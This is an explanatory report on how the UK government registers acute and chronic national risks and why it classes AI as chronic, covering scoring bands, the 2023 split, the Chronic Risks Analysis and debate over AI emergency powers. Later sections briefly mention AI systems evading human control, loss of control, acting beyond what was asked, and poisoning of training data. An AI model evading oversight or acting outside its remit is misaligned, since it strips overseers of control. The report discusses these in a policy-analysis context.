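# Acute and chronic risks in UK government planning, and the classing of AI as chronic

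## How the UK registers national risks, and what changed in 2023

The UK government keeps a list of emergencies that could seriously harm the country, such as pandemics, floods, terrorist attacks and power failures, and scores each for likelihood and damage. The full version, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), is classified. Since 2008 the government has published an unclassified version, the National Risk Register (NRR), which emergency planners and businesses use to decide what to prepare for. Since 2023 the register has covered only what the government calls acute risks. The government classes climate change, antimicrobial resistance (infections that no longer respond to drugs) and artificial intelligence as chronic risks, which it assesses separately.

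HM Government's *National Risk Register 2023 edition* (2023) defines acute risks as discrete events that may require an emergency response from government, such as a wildfire or a biological attack. It defines chronic risks as continuous challenges that erode the economy, the community, the way of life or national security. The response a risk requires is a better guide to its class than its speed, since the government wrote that chronic risks unfold over a longer period "generally, but not always". An acute risk may need emergency services, evacuations and crisis plans. A chronic risk also needs government action, but mostly through changes of strategy, operations or policy. Drought is on the acute list even though it can build for months, presumably because people may eventually need emergency water supplies.

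The official wording has since changed. HM Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes acute risks as "time bound" events needing a "sudden" response, and chronic risks as challenges that do their damage "over many years". It omits the earlier qualifier about timing, so anyone who read only the guide could fairly conclude that duration separates the two categories. A risk that might develop quickly without being a single event could be classed differently under the two wordings.

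Chronic risks can also make acute ones more likely or more severe. Climate change makes floods and wildfires more frequent and more severe, and a pandemic would kill more people if antibiotics no longer worked on the secondary infections. In *Climate Change*, a written answer to Parliament, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2025) said that officials consider longer-term risks and trends when they review the acute ones. The 2026 guide requires departments to provide evidence at every update of how chronic risks show up in acute events or make them worse.

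### How an acute risk gets its score

Each risk has an owner, the department or public body responsible for assessing it. The owner starts by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. Without this common rule, the NSRA could compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to an internal account of the method published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Owners must support the scenario with evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent.

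Hall (2023), in *UK risk register digest*, objected that deciding what counts as reasonable lets government bias and policy assumptions into the method. Hall, a former executive director of Resilience First, gave the example of the 2020 influenza scenario, which, in Hall's account, officials chose according to what the National Health Service could reasonably plan for. The Covid-19 pandemic was caused by a different kind of virus.

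The owner then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a fixed window. For accidents and natural hazards, the window is five years, and the estimate comes from data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, the window is two years because these threats can change much faster. For malicious risks, assessors weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and express the result as a percentage. Impact gets a separate score. The 2023 register uses the following bands, shown here with only deaths and cost from a longer list of impact measures.

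| Score | Likelihood: chance within the window | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The top likelihood band begins as low as 25% because everything in the assessment is a fairly unlikely event.

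The different windows make the scores slightly tricky to compare. If the chance is the same every year, 5–25% over five years is roughly 1–5.6% a year, while 5–25% over two years is roughly 2.5–13%. At either end of the band, a terrorist attack is therefore about two and a half times as likely in any given year as a flood in the same column. Hall thought both windows were too short and wanted at least ten years for every risk, arguing that a short horizon discourages discussion of emerging and highly uncertain risks.

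The impact score covers seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Assessors mark each from 0 to 5 and combine the marks into one number. Outside experts challenge the results, and officials attach a confidence rating based on the strength of the evidence. The likelihood and impact scores then place the risk on a five-by-five matrix, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies likelihood by about five and each step up multiplies the indicative cost by about ten.

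The top impact band has no upper limit. An accident that kills 1,001 people and a disaster that kills half a million get the same score for deaths, so the matrix is a poor way to distinguish a very bad event from a far worse one.

### The pandemic entry, step by step

Pandemic is risk number 56 in the 2026 register. Its owner is the Department of Health and Social Care, according to an earlier internal NSRA page, marked official-sensitive, that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published.

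In the 2026 guide's scenario, a new disease spreads quickly because nobody has immunity, and up to half the population falls ill. The Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, an online entry that still carries the risk's 2023 number, puts hospital admissions at 4% of people with symptoms and deaths at 2.5%. Half of a population of about 67 million is 33.5 million people, so 1.34 million would need hospital care and up to 840,000 would die. HM Government attributes the same totals to the 2025 register in a policy paper on pandemic preparedness.

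These numbers are for an unmitigated pandemic, with no successful government measures and no change in how people behave. They show the burden to plan for rather than forecast what would happen once vaccines and restrictions came in. The impact score is 5, and 840,000 deaths is hundreds of times the number needed for that score. The likelihood score is 4, a 5–25% chance within five years. These scores put pandemic in the top row of the matrix, one column from the right, in the same cell as failure of the water supply.

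The entry also lists what a response would need: disease surveillance, contact tracing, tests that laboratories can scale up, stockpiles of protective equipment, border measures and plans for managing excess deaths. In the scenario, the emergency stage lasts at least nine months. After that, the Cabinet Office expects response arrangements to continue through what it calls the "chronic stage" of the risk. So even the standard example of an acute risk has a long later phase that looks much like a chronic risk.

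### Who uses the register, and what a listing leads to

Much of the work happens locally. Local resilience forums, 38 in England and four in Wales, bring together the emergency services and other bodies that would respond to a disaster. Scotland has three regional partnerships and Northern Ireland has its own preparedness groups. All these groups can see both the classified and public assessments, and they produce community risk registers covering the highest-priority risks in their areas. Businesses, voluntary organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure use the public register to test their own plans. For a pandemic, the 2026 guide suggests that companies prepare for long staff absences and interruptions to international supply.

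When a risk is listed, a named central government body has to keep a scenario up to date and consider the capabilities it would require. HM Government's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response*, an implementation update, reported that the Cabinet Office and lead departments had also been reworking the governance of each catastrophic risk. Since July 2024 a single ministerial committee, the National Security Council (Resilience), has overseen medium- and long-term resilience.

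Listing a risk does not guarantee the right plan for it. A pandemic was near the top of the government's concerns for years before Covid-19, but the planning scenario was built around influenza. Planners had assumed that preparations for influenza would largely work for other diseases that spread through the air. After Covid-19, the government replaced that scenario with a more generic one.

Conversely, an event with no entry of its own can still be partly covered. The NSRA contains a representative range of emergencies, not every possible one, and the government uses this range to work out the effects that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties, contaminated land or the loss of essential services. Departments then plan for these common consequences by building capabilities to deal with them whatever the cause. For example, a hospital that loses power needs a working generator whether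 the cause was a storm, a technical fault or sabotage. According to the 2026 guide, national stockpiles and expert response teams serve the same purpose. Hall wanted the government to put more weight on this approach as the list of specific causes grew longer.

This approach is weak when an emergency has effects that are not on the common list, or when responders must understand the cause before they can stop it. For example, responders may know how to treat casualties but not how to contain whatever is causing them. This weakness matters more for some risks than for others.

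### What changed in 2023

Officials separated chronic from acute risks by leaving chronic risks out of the classified NSRA, completed in autumn 2022, and then out of the public register, published on 3 August 2023. The government's main stated reason was to make the register easier to use for people who plan for emergencies. The comparison below is with the previous edition, HM Government's *National Risk Register 2020 edition* (2020).

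| | 2020 register | 2023 register |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 38 entries on the matrix, many of them groups | 89 risks, under 63 numbers on the matrix |
| Likelihood | Chance in the next year | Chance in two years (malicious) or five (other) |
| Intended readers | Planners, businesses and the public | Planners, businesses and outside experts |
| Antimicrobial resistance, organised crime | Scored | Described as chronic, no score |
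| Climate change, AI | Described as long-term trends, no score | Described as chronic, no score |

The count rose from 38 to 89 partly because the government changed how it grouped risks, so the rise does not mean that the country had become more than twice as dangerous. In 2020 the government had merged similar risks, partly to protect sensitive information, and plotted the average position of each group. Cyber attacks, for example, were a single entry. The 2023 edition declassifies more detail and follows the structure of the classified assessment much more closely. It has eight separate entries for cyber attacks on targets such as gas supply, hospitals and a retail bank. Hall compared the 38 with the 63 on the new matrix, which is a closer match, though the grouping still differs.

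Only two of the four risks reported as dropped from the register in 2023 had been scored in the 2020 edition, a difference that press coverage at the time blurred. Owen (2023), in *Climate change dropped from government risk register*, reported that climate change, organised crime, AI and antimicrobial resistance had all been dropped, and rightly called it a major shift in approach. Antimicrobial resistance was number 27 on the 2020 matrix, and organised crime took up numbers 9 to 11. Climate change was discussed briefly in a section on long-term trends, where the government expressly declined to assess likelihood or impact. AI had never been on the list of emergencies, so the 2023 edition did not demote it. The 2020 edition mentioned it only in passing, beside quantum technologies, as something that would alter the economy and the nature of work.

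The 2020 register already contrasted "short-term, acute events such as a pandemic" with "longer-term chronic influences such as climate change", but these terms described where trends come from and did not determine which risks were included. Antimicrobial resistance appeared both among the long-term trends and as a scored risk, and nobody seems to have regarded that as a contradiction. In 2023 the government began using the distinction to decide which risks to include in the register, and made the type of response part of the definition.

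The register's contents have continued to change. Since January 2025, officials have reassessed risks more regularly instead of in one large exercise, according to HM Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025). The 2026 edition has 95 risks. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced seven additions, including interference in the democratic process. A similar risk, "undermining the democratic process", was number 8 on the 2020 matrix but had no entry in 2023.

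The government promised a separate process for the chronic risks it had removed from the 2023 register. The result was HM Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 chronic risks and came out in July 2025, almost two years after that register.

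## Why the government assesses chronic risks separately, and the objections

The government's first reason for assessing chronic risks separately is usability. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) adds that chronic risks needed a separate process for identifying and managing them.

On a list of emergencies, subjects such as antimicrobial resistance and organised crime take up pages that most planners cannot act on. A local emergency planner can do a lot about a flood, such as arranging warnings, shelters and pumps, but very little about antimicrobial resistance. The government tackles that through a five-year plan to reduce the need for antimicrobials, make better use of existing ones and invest in new ones. For organised crime, the National Crime Agency publishes its own assessment every year.

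This argument would be stronger if the two documents had different readers. The register is intended for practitioners, businesses and academics, and HM Government wrote the Chronic Risks Analysis (CRA) for the same groups plus policy makers. A company that wants to understand both acute and chronic risks now has to read both documents.

The technical argument is harder to dismiss. HM Government wrote in the CRA that the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes probability-based assessment "less effective". Estimating the chance that something will happen within two or five years is not useful when the harm is already happening. According to the 2023 register, antimicrobial resistance kills an estimated 7,600 people in the UK each year and organised crime costs at least £37 billion. Every year, both would be in the top band for likelihood, with antimicrobial resistance also in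 the top band for deaths and organised crime in the top band for cost. Planners could not tell from these ratings whether either problem was growing.

Scoring these risks is still possible, even if it is "less effective", and the 2020 register scored both. Officials could write a scenario such as a large hospital outbreak of a resistant infection and estimate its chance over five years. But the score would describe that one outbreak and miss the gradual loss of working antibiotics, which is the larger problem.

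### Who asked for the split

Officials made the change during what the UK Government called the most substantial review of the NSRA since it began. The Royal Academy of Engineering provided "external challenge", and a House of Lords inquiry informed the work. The government listed the focus on acute risks among the changes that "we identified", which leaves open who first proposed it.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning heard 85 witnesses and concluded in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that the government's process failed to account for chronic risks or for risks that trigger one another. The committee also found a bias against unlikely but very damaging risks, and warned that scoring risks by likelihood and impact could create false confidence.

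In its summary, the committee asked for a more dynamic assessment, directly linked to preparation and response, but not for two lists. Officials could answer the complaint that a process neglects chronic risks either by assessing them better in the main document or by assessing them elsewhere. The committee also wanted the government to put less effort into forecasting individual risks and more into general resilience, whereas the 2023 register described 89 individual risks. Members advised two ministers privately on possible amendments to the NSRA, so the published report may not contain all their advice.

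The UK Government replied that it agreed with the "spirit" of the report, and it accepted many of the recommendations. It said it had already identified many of the same improvements through its own reviews and other reports, including one by the National Audit Office on preparedness for Covid-19, so it is difficult to credit any particular change to the Lords.

The 2023 register refers readers to the Integrated Review Refresh, that year's update of the government's security and foreign policy, for the new process on chronic risks. Officials had finished the acute-only NSRA in autumn 2022, so chronic risks were removed before the government announced the new process in the Refresh. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that works on extreme risks, describes the proposed process in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) as a cross-government exercise to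 find the country's vulnerabilities to chronic risks, which would focus less on likelihood alone and more on preparedness.

### How the Chronic Risks Analysis works

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science developed the method together. HM Government calls the result its first bespoke assessment of medium- to long-term risks. The team chose the risks by consulting officials and outside experts, then followed the same procedure for each.

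The team first reviews the literature, and experts from government and universities challenge its findings, to produce a description of where the risk stands now. The team then looks ahead using existing government scenarios, or runs workshops to create them where none exist. HM Government says that the analysis is not meant to predict the future. Finally, the team maps which chronic and acute risks are most likely to affect each other, and builds combined scenarios that policy makers can use to test their plans.

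The CRA sorts the risks into seven themes. The last column of the table gives an entry from the 2023 register that the chronic risk in the same row could plausibly make worse. These pairings are illustrative and do not come from the CRA.

| Theme | Risks named | Example of a chronic risk | Related acute risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 3 | Changes in the nature of terrorism | Attack in a public space |
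| Technology and cyber security | 5 | Changes in cyber security threats | Cyber attack on the health system |
| Geopolitical | 2 | State threats | Loss of transatlantic telecoms cables |
| Environmental | 4 | Climate change | Wildfire |
| Societal | 3 | Disinformation and misinformation | Public disorder |
| Biosecurity | 6 | Animal diseases | Outbreak of foot and mouth disease |
| Economic | 3 | Reliance on global supply chains | Disruption to oil trade routes |

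Some subjects appear in both documents, so a chronic listing does not rule out an acute entry on the same subject. The government classes a terrorist attack as an acute risk and changes in the nature of terrorism as a chronic one, and it treats animal disease in the same way.

HM Government provides assessments for 25 of the 26 risks counted in the table, although it states that it provides one for each. The missing assessment is on end-to-end encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. HM Government describes this as a rapidly evolving risk and says its analysis is "under review".

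The CRA also has no scores for likelihood or impact, so readers cannot tell from it whether the government is more worried about biodiversity loss or plant pests, or compare either with a pandemic. The countermeasures it mentions are examples of past or present activity, and HM Government warns that they may not represent current policy. The CRA can help readers think about the risks, but it is far from a plan for dealing with them.

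HM Government suggests that organisations use it in workshops. Participants choose several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and write short scenarios in which these combine. In the government's example, AI helps criminals design ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Firms try to hire more people to defend their systems, but a shortage of skilled workers leaves many exposed. Participants then pick their most challenging scenario, follow its consequences from one year ahead to 20 years and beyond, and choose three priorities for action.

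Pat McFadden, the responsible minister at the time, wrote in the foreword that each risk was evolving "every hour, every day". He also promised a new edition before the end of this Parliament, which can last until mid-2029. Editions could therefore be four years apart, whereas officials update the NSRA on a rolling basis.

### How a chronic risk reaches an acute score

A chronic risk can still affect the register by changing the score of an acute one. In an invented example, attackers have a 2% chance each year of carrying out a certain cyber attack. If the years are independent, the chance of no attack in two years is 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.04%. The chance of at least one attack in the two-year window is therefore about 4.0%, which gives a likelihood score of 3.

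Suppose a chronic risk, such as the spread of better hacking tools, doubles the yearly chance of the attack to 4%. The two-year chance becomes 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, and the score rises to 4. The attack moves one column to the right on the matrix, although the chronic risk that caused the change has no score of its own.

The bands are so wide that a large change in likelihood can leave the score unchanged. If the yearly chance rose from 3% to 12%, the two-year chance would rise from about 5.9% to 22.6%, but both would score 4. Planners would have to read the supporting evidence to discover that the yearly chance had quadrupled.

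The 2026 rule that risk owners must provide evidence of such links is therefore important. HM Government names AI, climate change and reliance on global supply chains among the chronic risks that owners must consider, and they can do so without waiting for a new edition of the CRA.

However, the rule applies only to risks that already have an acute entry. If a chronic risk could cause an emergency unlike anything in the NSRA, no owner would have to write about it. The rule also does not lengthen the scoring windows. According to the Environment Agency, 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding, and climate change could raise the number to 8 million by 2050. A flood score covers five years, so it can reflect only the early part of that increase.

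### What the critics wanted

Much of the press attention in 2023 went to climate change, which the register had not previously scored. The register kept its entries for floods, wildfires and heatwaves, through which climate change causes sudden damage, and the CRA now has a chapter on it. The objection is more persuasive for antimicrobial resistance, because the register has no entry for the deaths that resistance causes in an ordinary year.

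The delay before the CRA is harder to defend. By the time it appeared, chronic risks had been out of the classified assessment for well over two years. The government said it continued to address them through policy and operational work. This was a reasonable reply for antimicrobial resistance, climate change and organised crime, because each already had a law, a national plan or a regular assessment. It was less reassuring for newer risks, where departments had less work to rely on.

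CLTR argued that removing chronic risks from the register made a timely and thorough assessment of them important, though it did not ask the government to put them back. It said the assessment should look 15 to 25 years ahead and include extreme risks. The CRA partly meets the call for a longer horizon, since its workshop exercise extends to 20 years and beyond.

Separate assessments could make extreme risks easier to miss, because a very severe but improbable outcome might be left out of both. The CRA's workshop guidance warns against "overly utopian or dystopian" discussion, on the grounds that the future will probably be mixed, though it also encourages an opening session in which nobody rejects an idea as too improbable. For acute risks, the reasonable worst-case rule excludes highly unlikely variations. Each rule is sensible for its own purpose, since planners cannot prepare for everything.

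CLTR also wanted the government to assess vulnerability to acute risks as well as chronic ones. Officials would ask whether existing protections work, what crisis plans exist and how quickly the danger could develop. This is especially useful when nobody can estimate an event's likelihood with much confidence, because officials can still examine the plans for it.

The government now does some of this separately from the scores. The Cabinet Office's implementation report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), describes an internal assessment of 23 response capabilities against reasonable worst-case scenarios. In 2026, the government set up the first dedicated team to challenge that assessment. These checks should reveal gaps in preparations for known emergencies, but they start from scenarios officials have already chosen.

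The most persistent criticism concerns the connections between risks. In 2023, CLTR asked what would happen if an attack on a NATO member coincided with crippling cyber attacks on Britain's electricity and telecoms networks and the release of a biological agent in London. In *Are we ready?* (2026), the House of Lords National Resilience Committee found that resilience plans were "largely out of date". They dealt with a power cut, a cyber attack or a water supply failure on its own, but not with several emergencies happening together or setting each other off, which the committee called a "polycrisis".

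The House of Lords National Resilience Committee discussed chronic and acute risks in a chapter on interconnected threats. One witness, Sian Jones, told the committee that the country faced acute shocks such as floods and pandemics as well as chronic risks such as climate change. The committee also complained that most of the government's many resilience plans and strategies did not link up. It recommended a single national strategy and a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, according to UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026).

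According to Williams (2026), who summarised the committee's report for the consultancy SAMI in *Are we ready?*, the committee wanted the NSRA, the register, departmental plans and national exercises to test scenarios in which risks interact. Williams reports that the committee also warned against treating emerging threats as distant or hypothetical, and wanted officials to include identified threats in risk assessments and exercises. SAMI has worked with the Cabinet Office on methods for studying interacting risks, so it has a commercial interest in the recommendation to test them.

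In 2021, the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning criticised the government for preparing for individual risks in isolation. The register still scored some chronic risks alongside acute ones at the time, so the split did not create this problem, and recombining the lists would not be enough to fix it. But separate lists make it easier to overlook how a slow trend could lead to a sudden emergency. The government relies on the CRA's mapping and the 2026 evidence rule to prevent that.

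The Cabinet Office is planning independent panels to examine preparations for crises that affect the whole system, and ran a pilot in December 2025. It also expects to change the NSRA's method from 2027, and is reviewing it so that it can consider "multiple risk-scenarios". That phrase could mean several versions of one risk or several risks at once, and only the second would answer the Lords' objection.

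## How official documents have described AI, 2023 to 2026

In the 2023 register, the UK Government called AI "another risk being examined by the government", with implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". For example, it said AI could increase harmful misinformation and disinformation, or make the economy less competitive if the country handled it badly.

Both examples are mostly slow harms. A planner would learn that AI can pose acute risks, but not what an AI emergency might look like or which department would deal with one.

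The government then listed AI, climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime as examples of chronic risks "previously found in the NRR". The description fits AI least well, since the 2020 edition had mentioned it only in passing. The government also wrote that organised crime "is now being defined as a chronic risk", but wrote nothing as definite about AI.

Most of the AI entry is about opportunities and policy, such as faster drug research, the 2021 National AI Strategy and the first global summit on AI safety, which the UK was about to host. The government gave a death toll for antimicrobial resistance and a cost for organised crime, but for AI it mentioned only "a range of potential risks" and uncertainty about the technology's "transformative impact".

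Some press reports in 2023 said that the government had "officially classed" AI as a chronic risk. The list supports that reading, but the sentence about chronic and acute implications does not. More accurately, officials had put AI with the chronic risks while still examining it. The difference mattered little to emergency planners at the time, because none of the 89 acute risks had AI in its title.

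### The 2025 register

HM Government kept the hedged sentence word for word in the edition of 16 January 2025, so AI was still "being examined" 17 months later. However, it replaced the four descriptive entries with a table of 26 "drivers of chronic risk", one of which was "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)".

One page therefore described AI as under examination, while the next included it in a finished table of chronic risks. Perhaps officials added the table without updating the old paragraph. The analysis behind the table was still classified, so for the next six months the public could see that AI was listed but not why.

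The 2025 edition also has a table of changes to the acute risks, covering 11 entries. Officials updated the scenarios for cyber attacks on healthcare and transport, but the table does not mention AI as a reason.

### The AI chapter of the Chronic Risks Analysis

The Chronic Risks Analysis, published in July 2025, set out the government's reasoning and gave AI four pages. It defined AI as machines performing cognitive functions such as learning, reasoning and decision-making, and focused on frontier AI, meaning highly capable models that can do a wide range of tasks. Its definition said that rapid advances pose "enduring challenges": AI could outpace safety measures, people could misuse it, and it could disrupt society and the economy. The rest of the chapter is almost entirely about misuse and disruption.

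HM Government, citing a 2023 government review, reported that the computing power used to train AI models was doubling every three to four months. At that rate it grows 8 to 16 times larger each year, which is very fast for something listed as a long-term challenge. The chapter's examples of what AI can do are more modest: generating content, passing exams and making images from text. The chapter does not mention AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, although companies were already selling them.

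Many of the harms in the chapter build up gradually. Biased training data can lead to unfair decisions, and HM Government suggested that a lack of diversity among developers could make this worse. It also raised concerns about privacy, copyright, energy use and unequal access between countries. It was undecided about jobs, since businesses might use AI to assist their staff instead of replacing them, but automation could also reduce employment and therefore income tax receipts. Repetitive roles in finance and insurance seemed especially exposed to automation.

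Other harms are deliberate. Attackers can poison a model by inserting harmful material into its training data, and criminals can use AI for fraud or to produce child sexual abuse material. HM Government expected that, in the short term, easier access to AI, particularly open-source models, could help less sophisticated attackers. It also thought AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust of government and the media, especially among people affected by job losses. In the longer term, it saw a possible arms race between countries, which would make global agreement on misuse harder to reach.

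The chapter ends with a diagram of connections to other risks.

| Connected risk | Type | How AI could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Organised crime | Chronic | Makes gangs more effective and harder to detect |
| Fraud and illicit finance | Chronic | Produces more convincing false information and automates fraud |
| Disproportionate impact on vulnerable people | Chronic | Causes harm through biased data and increases inequality through job losses |
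| Dominance of global technology companies | Chronic | Gives more power to the companies that own the leading tools |
| Disinformation and misinformation | Chronic | Makes false material more convincing |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Acute | Helps attackers design biological weapons |
| Cyber attack | Acute | Helps attackers organise more sophisticated attacks |

Both of the chapter's acute examples are sudden events in which a person uses AI to cause harm. The chapter does not link AI to an accident, although the CRA elsewhere links reliance on digital platforms to a technological failure in the financial system. The chapter also does not mention loss of control, in which autonomous AI systems act outside human oversight. The closest it comes is an undeveloped remark that AI could outpace safety measures.

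HM Government gave three examples of measures against AI risks. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced systems and advises governments on their dangers. The NHS AI Lab brings together health providers, academics and technology companies. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, announced in 2024, works with universities and the intelligence agencies on cyber resilience. None of the three is an arrangement for responding to an emergency, which is reasonable in a document about chronic risks as long as AI emergencies are covered elsewhere.

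### The question about loss of control

On 20 February 2026, Iqbal Mohamed MP asked the Cabinet Office whether the next register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the written answer five days later, did not confirm or rule this out. The minister said the government keeps all risks in the register under review so that the scenarios are suitable for emergency planning. AI was already in the 2025 register "as a chronic risk" and in the CRA. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) also had its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios.

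This was firmer than the 2025 register, which still described AI as having implications for both acute and chronic risks. It also did little to answer Mohamed's question about scenarios for emergency planning. The CRA's AI chapter does not discuss loss of control, and of the documents Jarvis mentioned, only DSIT's register is known to cover it.

Ministers have described that register only in outline. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer to the House of Lords, Vallance (2024) said that DSIT set up a Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 to identify, assess and prepare for AI risks. This team maintains the register, which lists individual risks to national security, the economy and society. In an earlier answer with the same title, Bhatti (2024), then a DSIT minister, said that the team finds an owner for each risk elsewhere in government. DSIT itself is responsible for measures that apply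 across several risks.

An MP also asked whether DSIT had a deadline for acting once a risk was on the register. Bhatti (2024) replied, in another answer under the same title, that the right plan depends on the risk and that another department often leads. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with the team, which would help the team decide where to spend money on finding causes and remedies.

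In early 2024 the department was asked how many risks the register contained. It gave no number but said that publication would begin "from Spring 2024", according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary answers. In December 2024, after a change of government, Vallance said only that ministers were considering how best to engage the public on AI risks. Neither he nor Jarvis pointed to a published version.

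The answers show that the government has written loss-of-control scenarios. They do not show what happens in the scenarios, how likely officials think they are, who would lead the response, or whether emergency planners outside central government can read them. Local resilience forums can see the classified NSRA, so they could read an entry there, but they might not be able to read one in DSIT's register.

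In March 2026, DSIT answered several related questions, including one about how the government coordinates preparedness for loss of control. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said that many experts take the possibility seriously and described research at AISI, which studies whether models could evade human control and how inclined they are to behave in ways their developers did not intend. AISI also supports outside research through a fund of up to £27 million, according to a companion answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. This work could make a loss of control less likely, but it is not a plan for responding to one.

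In another answer with the same title and date, about risk modelling for frontier AI, Narayan (2026) described the institute's role but did not say whether the modelling was adequate. In a further answer in the series, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government's preparations allow for the possibility that AI will advance very quickly and transform society and national security. That possibility is hard to reconcile with classing AI as a chronic risk, a category for challenges that do their damage over many years.

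The House of Lords Library notes that current and previous governments have acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI and supported efforts to reduce it. The disagreement is about whether to class that risk as an emergency.

### The 2026 register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* came out on 14 July 2026, less than five months after Jarvis's answer. It has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, for a total of 95. HM Government's guide to the register describes seven additions, including interference in the democratic process, disruption to the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas transmission network. The Cabinet Office also counted seven, but its examples include a cyber attack on police systems, which the guide does not name. This may be what the guide calls disruption to the criminal justice system, since otherwise there would be eight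 additions.

Five of the new entries involve digital systems. The scores for the three attacks below come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, and the other two from the matrix in the guide.

| New entry | What happens | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | Attackers disrupt shared data centres and steal data | 4 | 3 |
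| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | Malware leaves a water company unable to control its systems | 4 | 3 |
| Cyber attack on police systems | Police lose access to intelligence and operational information | 4 | 3 |
| Disruption to data infrastructure | An accident or technical failure interrupts services nationally | 4 | 4 |
| Digital resilience failure | Communications, transport, finance and emergency services shut down | 4 | 4 |

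Infosecurity Magazine puts the last entry's likelihood at between 1% and over 25%, and its impact at between moderate and catastrophic. These ranges presumably reflect the uncertainty that officials show around each score.

AI is an aggravating factor in the cyber entries. HM Government wrote that AI can automate cyber attacks, making them faster and more efficient and allowing less skilled people to carry them out. Officials based the digital resilience entry on the outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Preparations for such an outage would help somewhat if an AI system caused a similar failure, because many of the effects would be the same. They would help less if the system kept acting while engineers tried to restore services.

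The new entry on democratic interference is also connected to AI. Infosecurity Magazine says such interference could include attacks on election infrastructure, leaks of hacked material and "deterioration of the online information space". The last could include AI-generated disinformation, which was the government's first example of an AI harm in 2023. Such disinformation can now contribute to the score of an acute risk, although AI itself remains on the chronic list.

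The guide gives "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. It does not repeat the 2023 statement that AI has implications for both acute and chronic risks, but HM Government says it monitors how AI affects the risks in the register, and it requires risk owners to provide evidence of such effects. This keeps part of the 2023 position, because officials accept that AI can make emergencies worse. However, none of the additions that the guide and the Cabinet Office describe starts with an AI system acting on its own.

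When the register came out, Darren Jones, the minister responsible, told Parliament that the speed of AI's evolution required attention. Three months later, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced further measures to protect the country from increasingly powerful AI.

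## The case for planning for AI emergencies, and where the two sides differ

When the 2023 register came out, CLTR put AI first on its list of ten areas for further work and noted that none of the acute entries dealt with it. CLTR wrote that AI could worsen accidents, cyber attacks, and misinformation and disinformation. It did not ask officials to take AI off the chronic list, and it did not need to, because a risk can have both chronic and acute forms. The government later treated both terrorism and animal disease this way.

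Two of those three gaps have narrowed. In the 2026 register, officials describe how AI can speed up cyber attacks, and its entry on democratic interference could cover AI-generated disinformation. Accidents are still a gap, particularly those in which an AI system does something nobody asked for.

By 2025, CLTR had turned from the register to what ministers could do in a crisis. In *Preparing for AI security incidents*, which came out in September that year, CLTR argued that the government lacks the powers to intervene and depends on voluntary commitments from AI companies, which it called "imperfect and fragile". Gevao, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, sets out the four parts of CLTR's proposed framework, which copies the UK's approach to biological security:

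- **Anticipation:** officials get information about threats from advanced AI, so that they can assess risks and write scenarios.
- **Prevention:** government and companies manage the threats they already know about.
- **Preparation:** officials regularly test the country's readiness, with leading AI companies taking part.
- **Response:** ministers can legally direct AI companies during an acute incident.

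CLTR wanted most of this in the government's long-delayed AI bill. According to TIME, it made 34 proposals, including powers to make companies share information and to restrict public access to their models in an emergency. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that the approach assumes "more dangerous models more widely deployed" than anyone would ideally want. The proposals are meant to work even if the models themselves are weakly regulated, which may make them more acceptable to a government that wants to stay on good terms with American AI companies.

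Some MPs have made a similar argument. In a debate on 2 June 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), the Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel said that Britain was "helpless to act in an AI emergency" because ministers could not shut down a data centre. Sobel had proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates security rules for essential services. The explanatory statement in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* describes "last-resort powers" for emergencies in which AI in a data centre could cause large-scale harm. Computer Weekly reported that Control AI, which campaigns for stricter regulation, backed the amendment.

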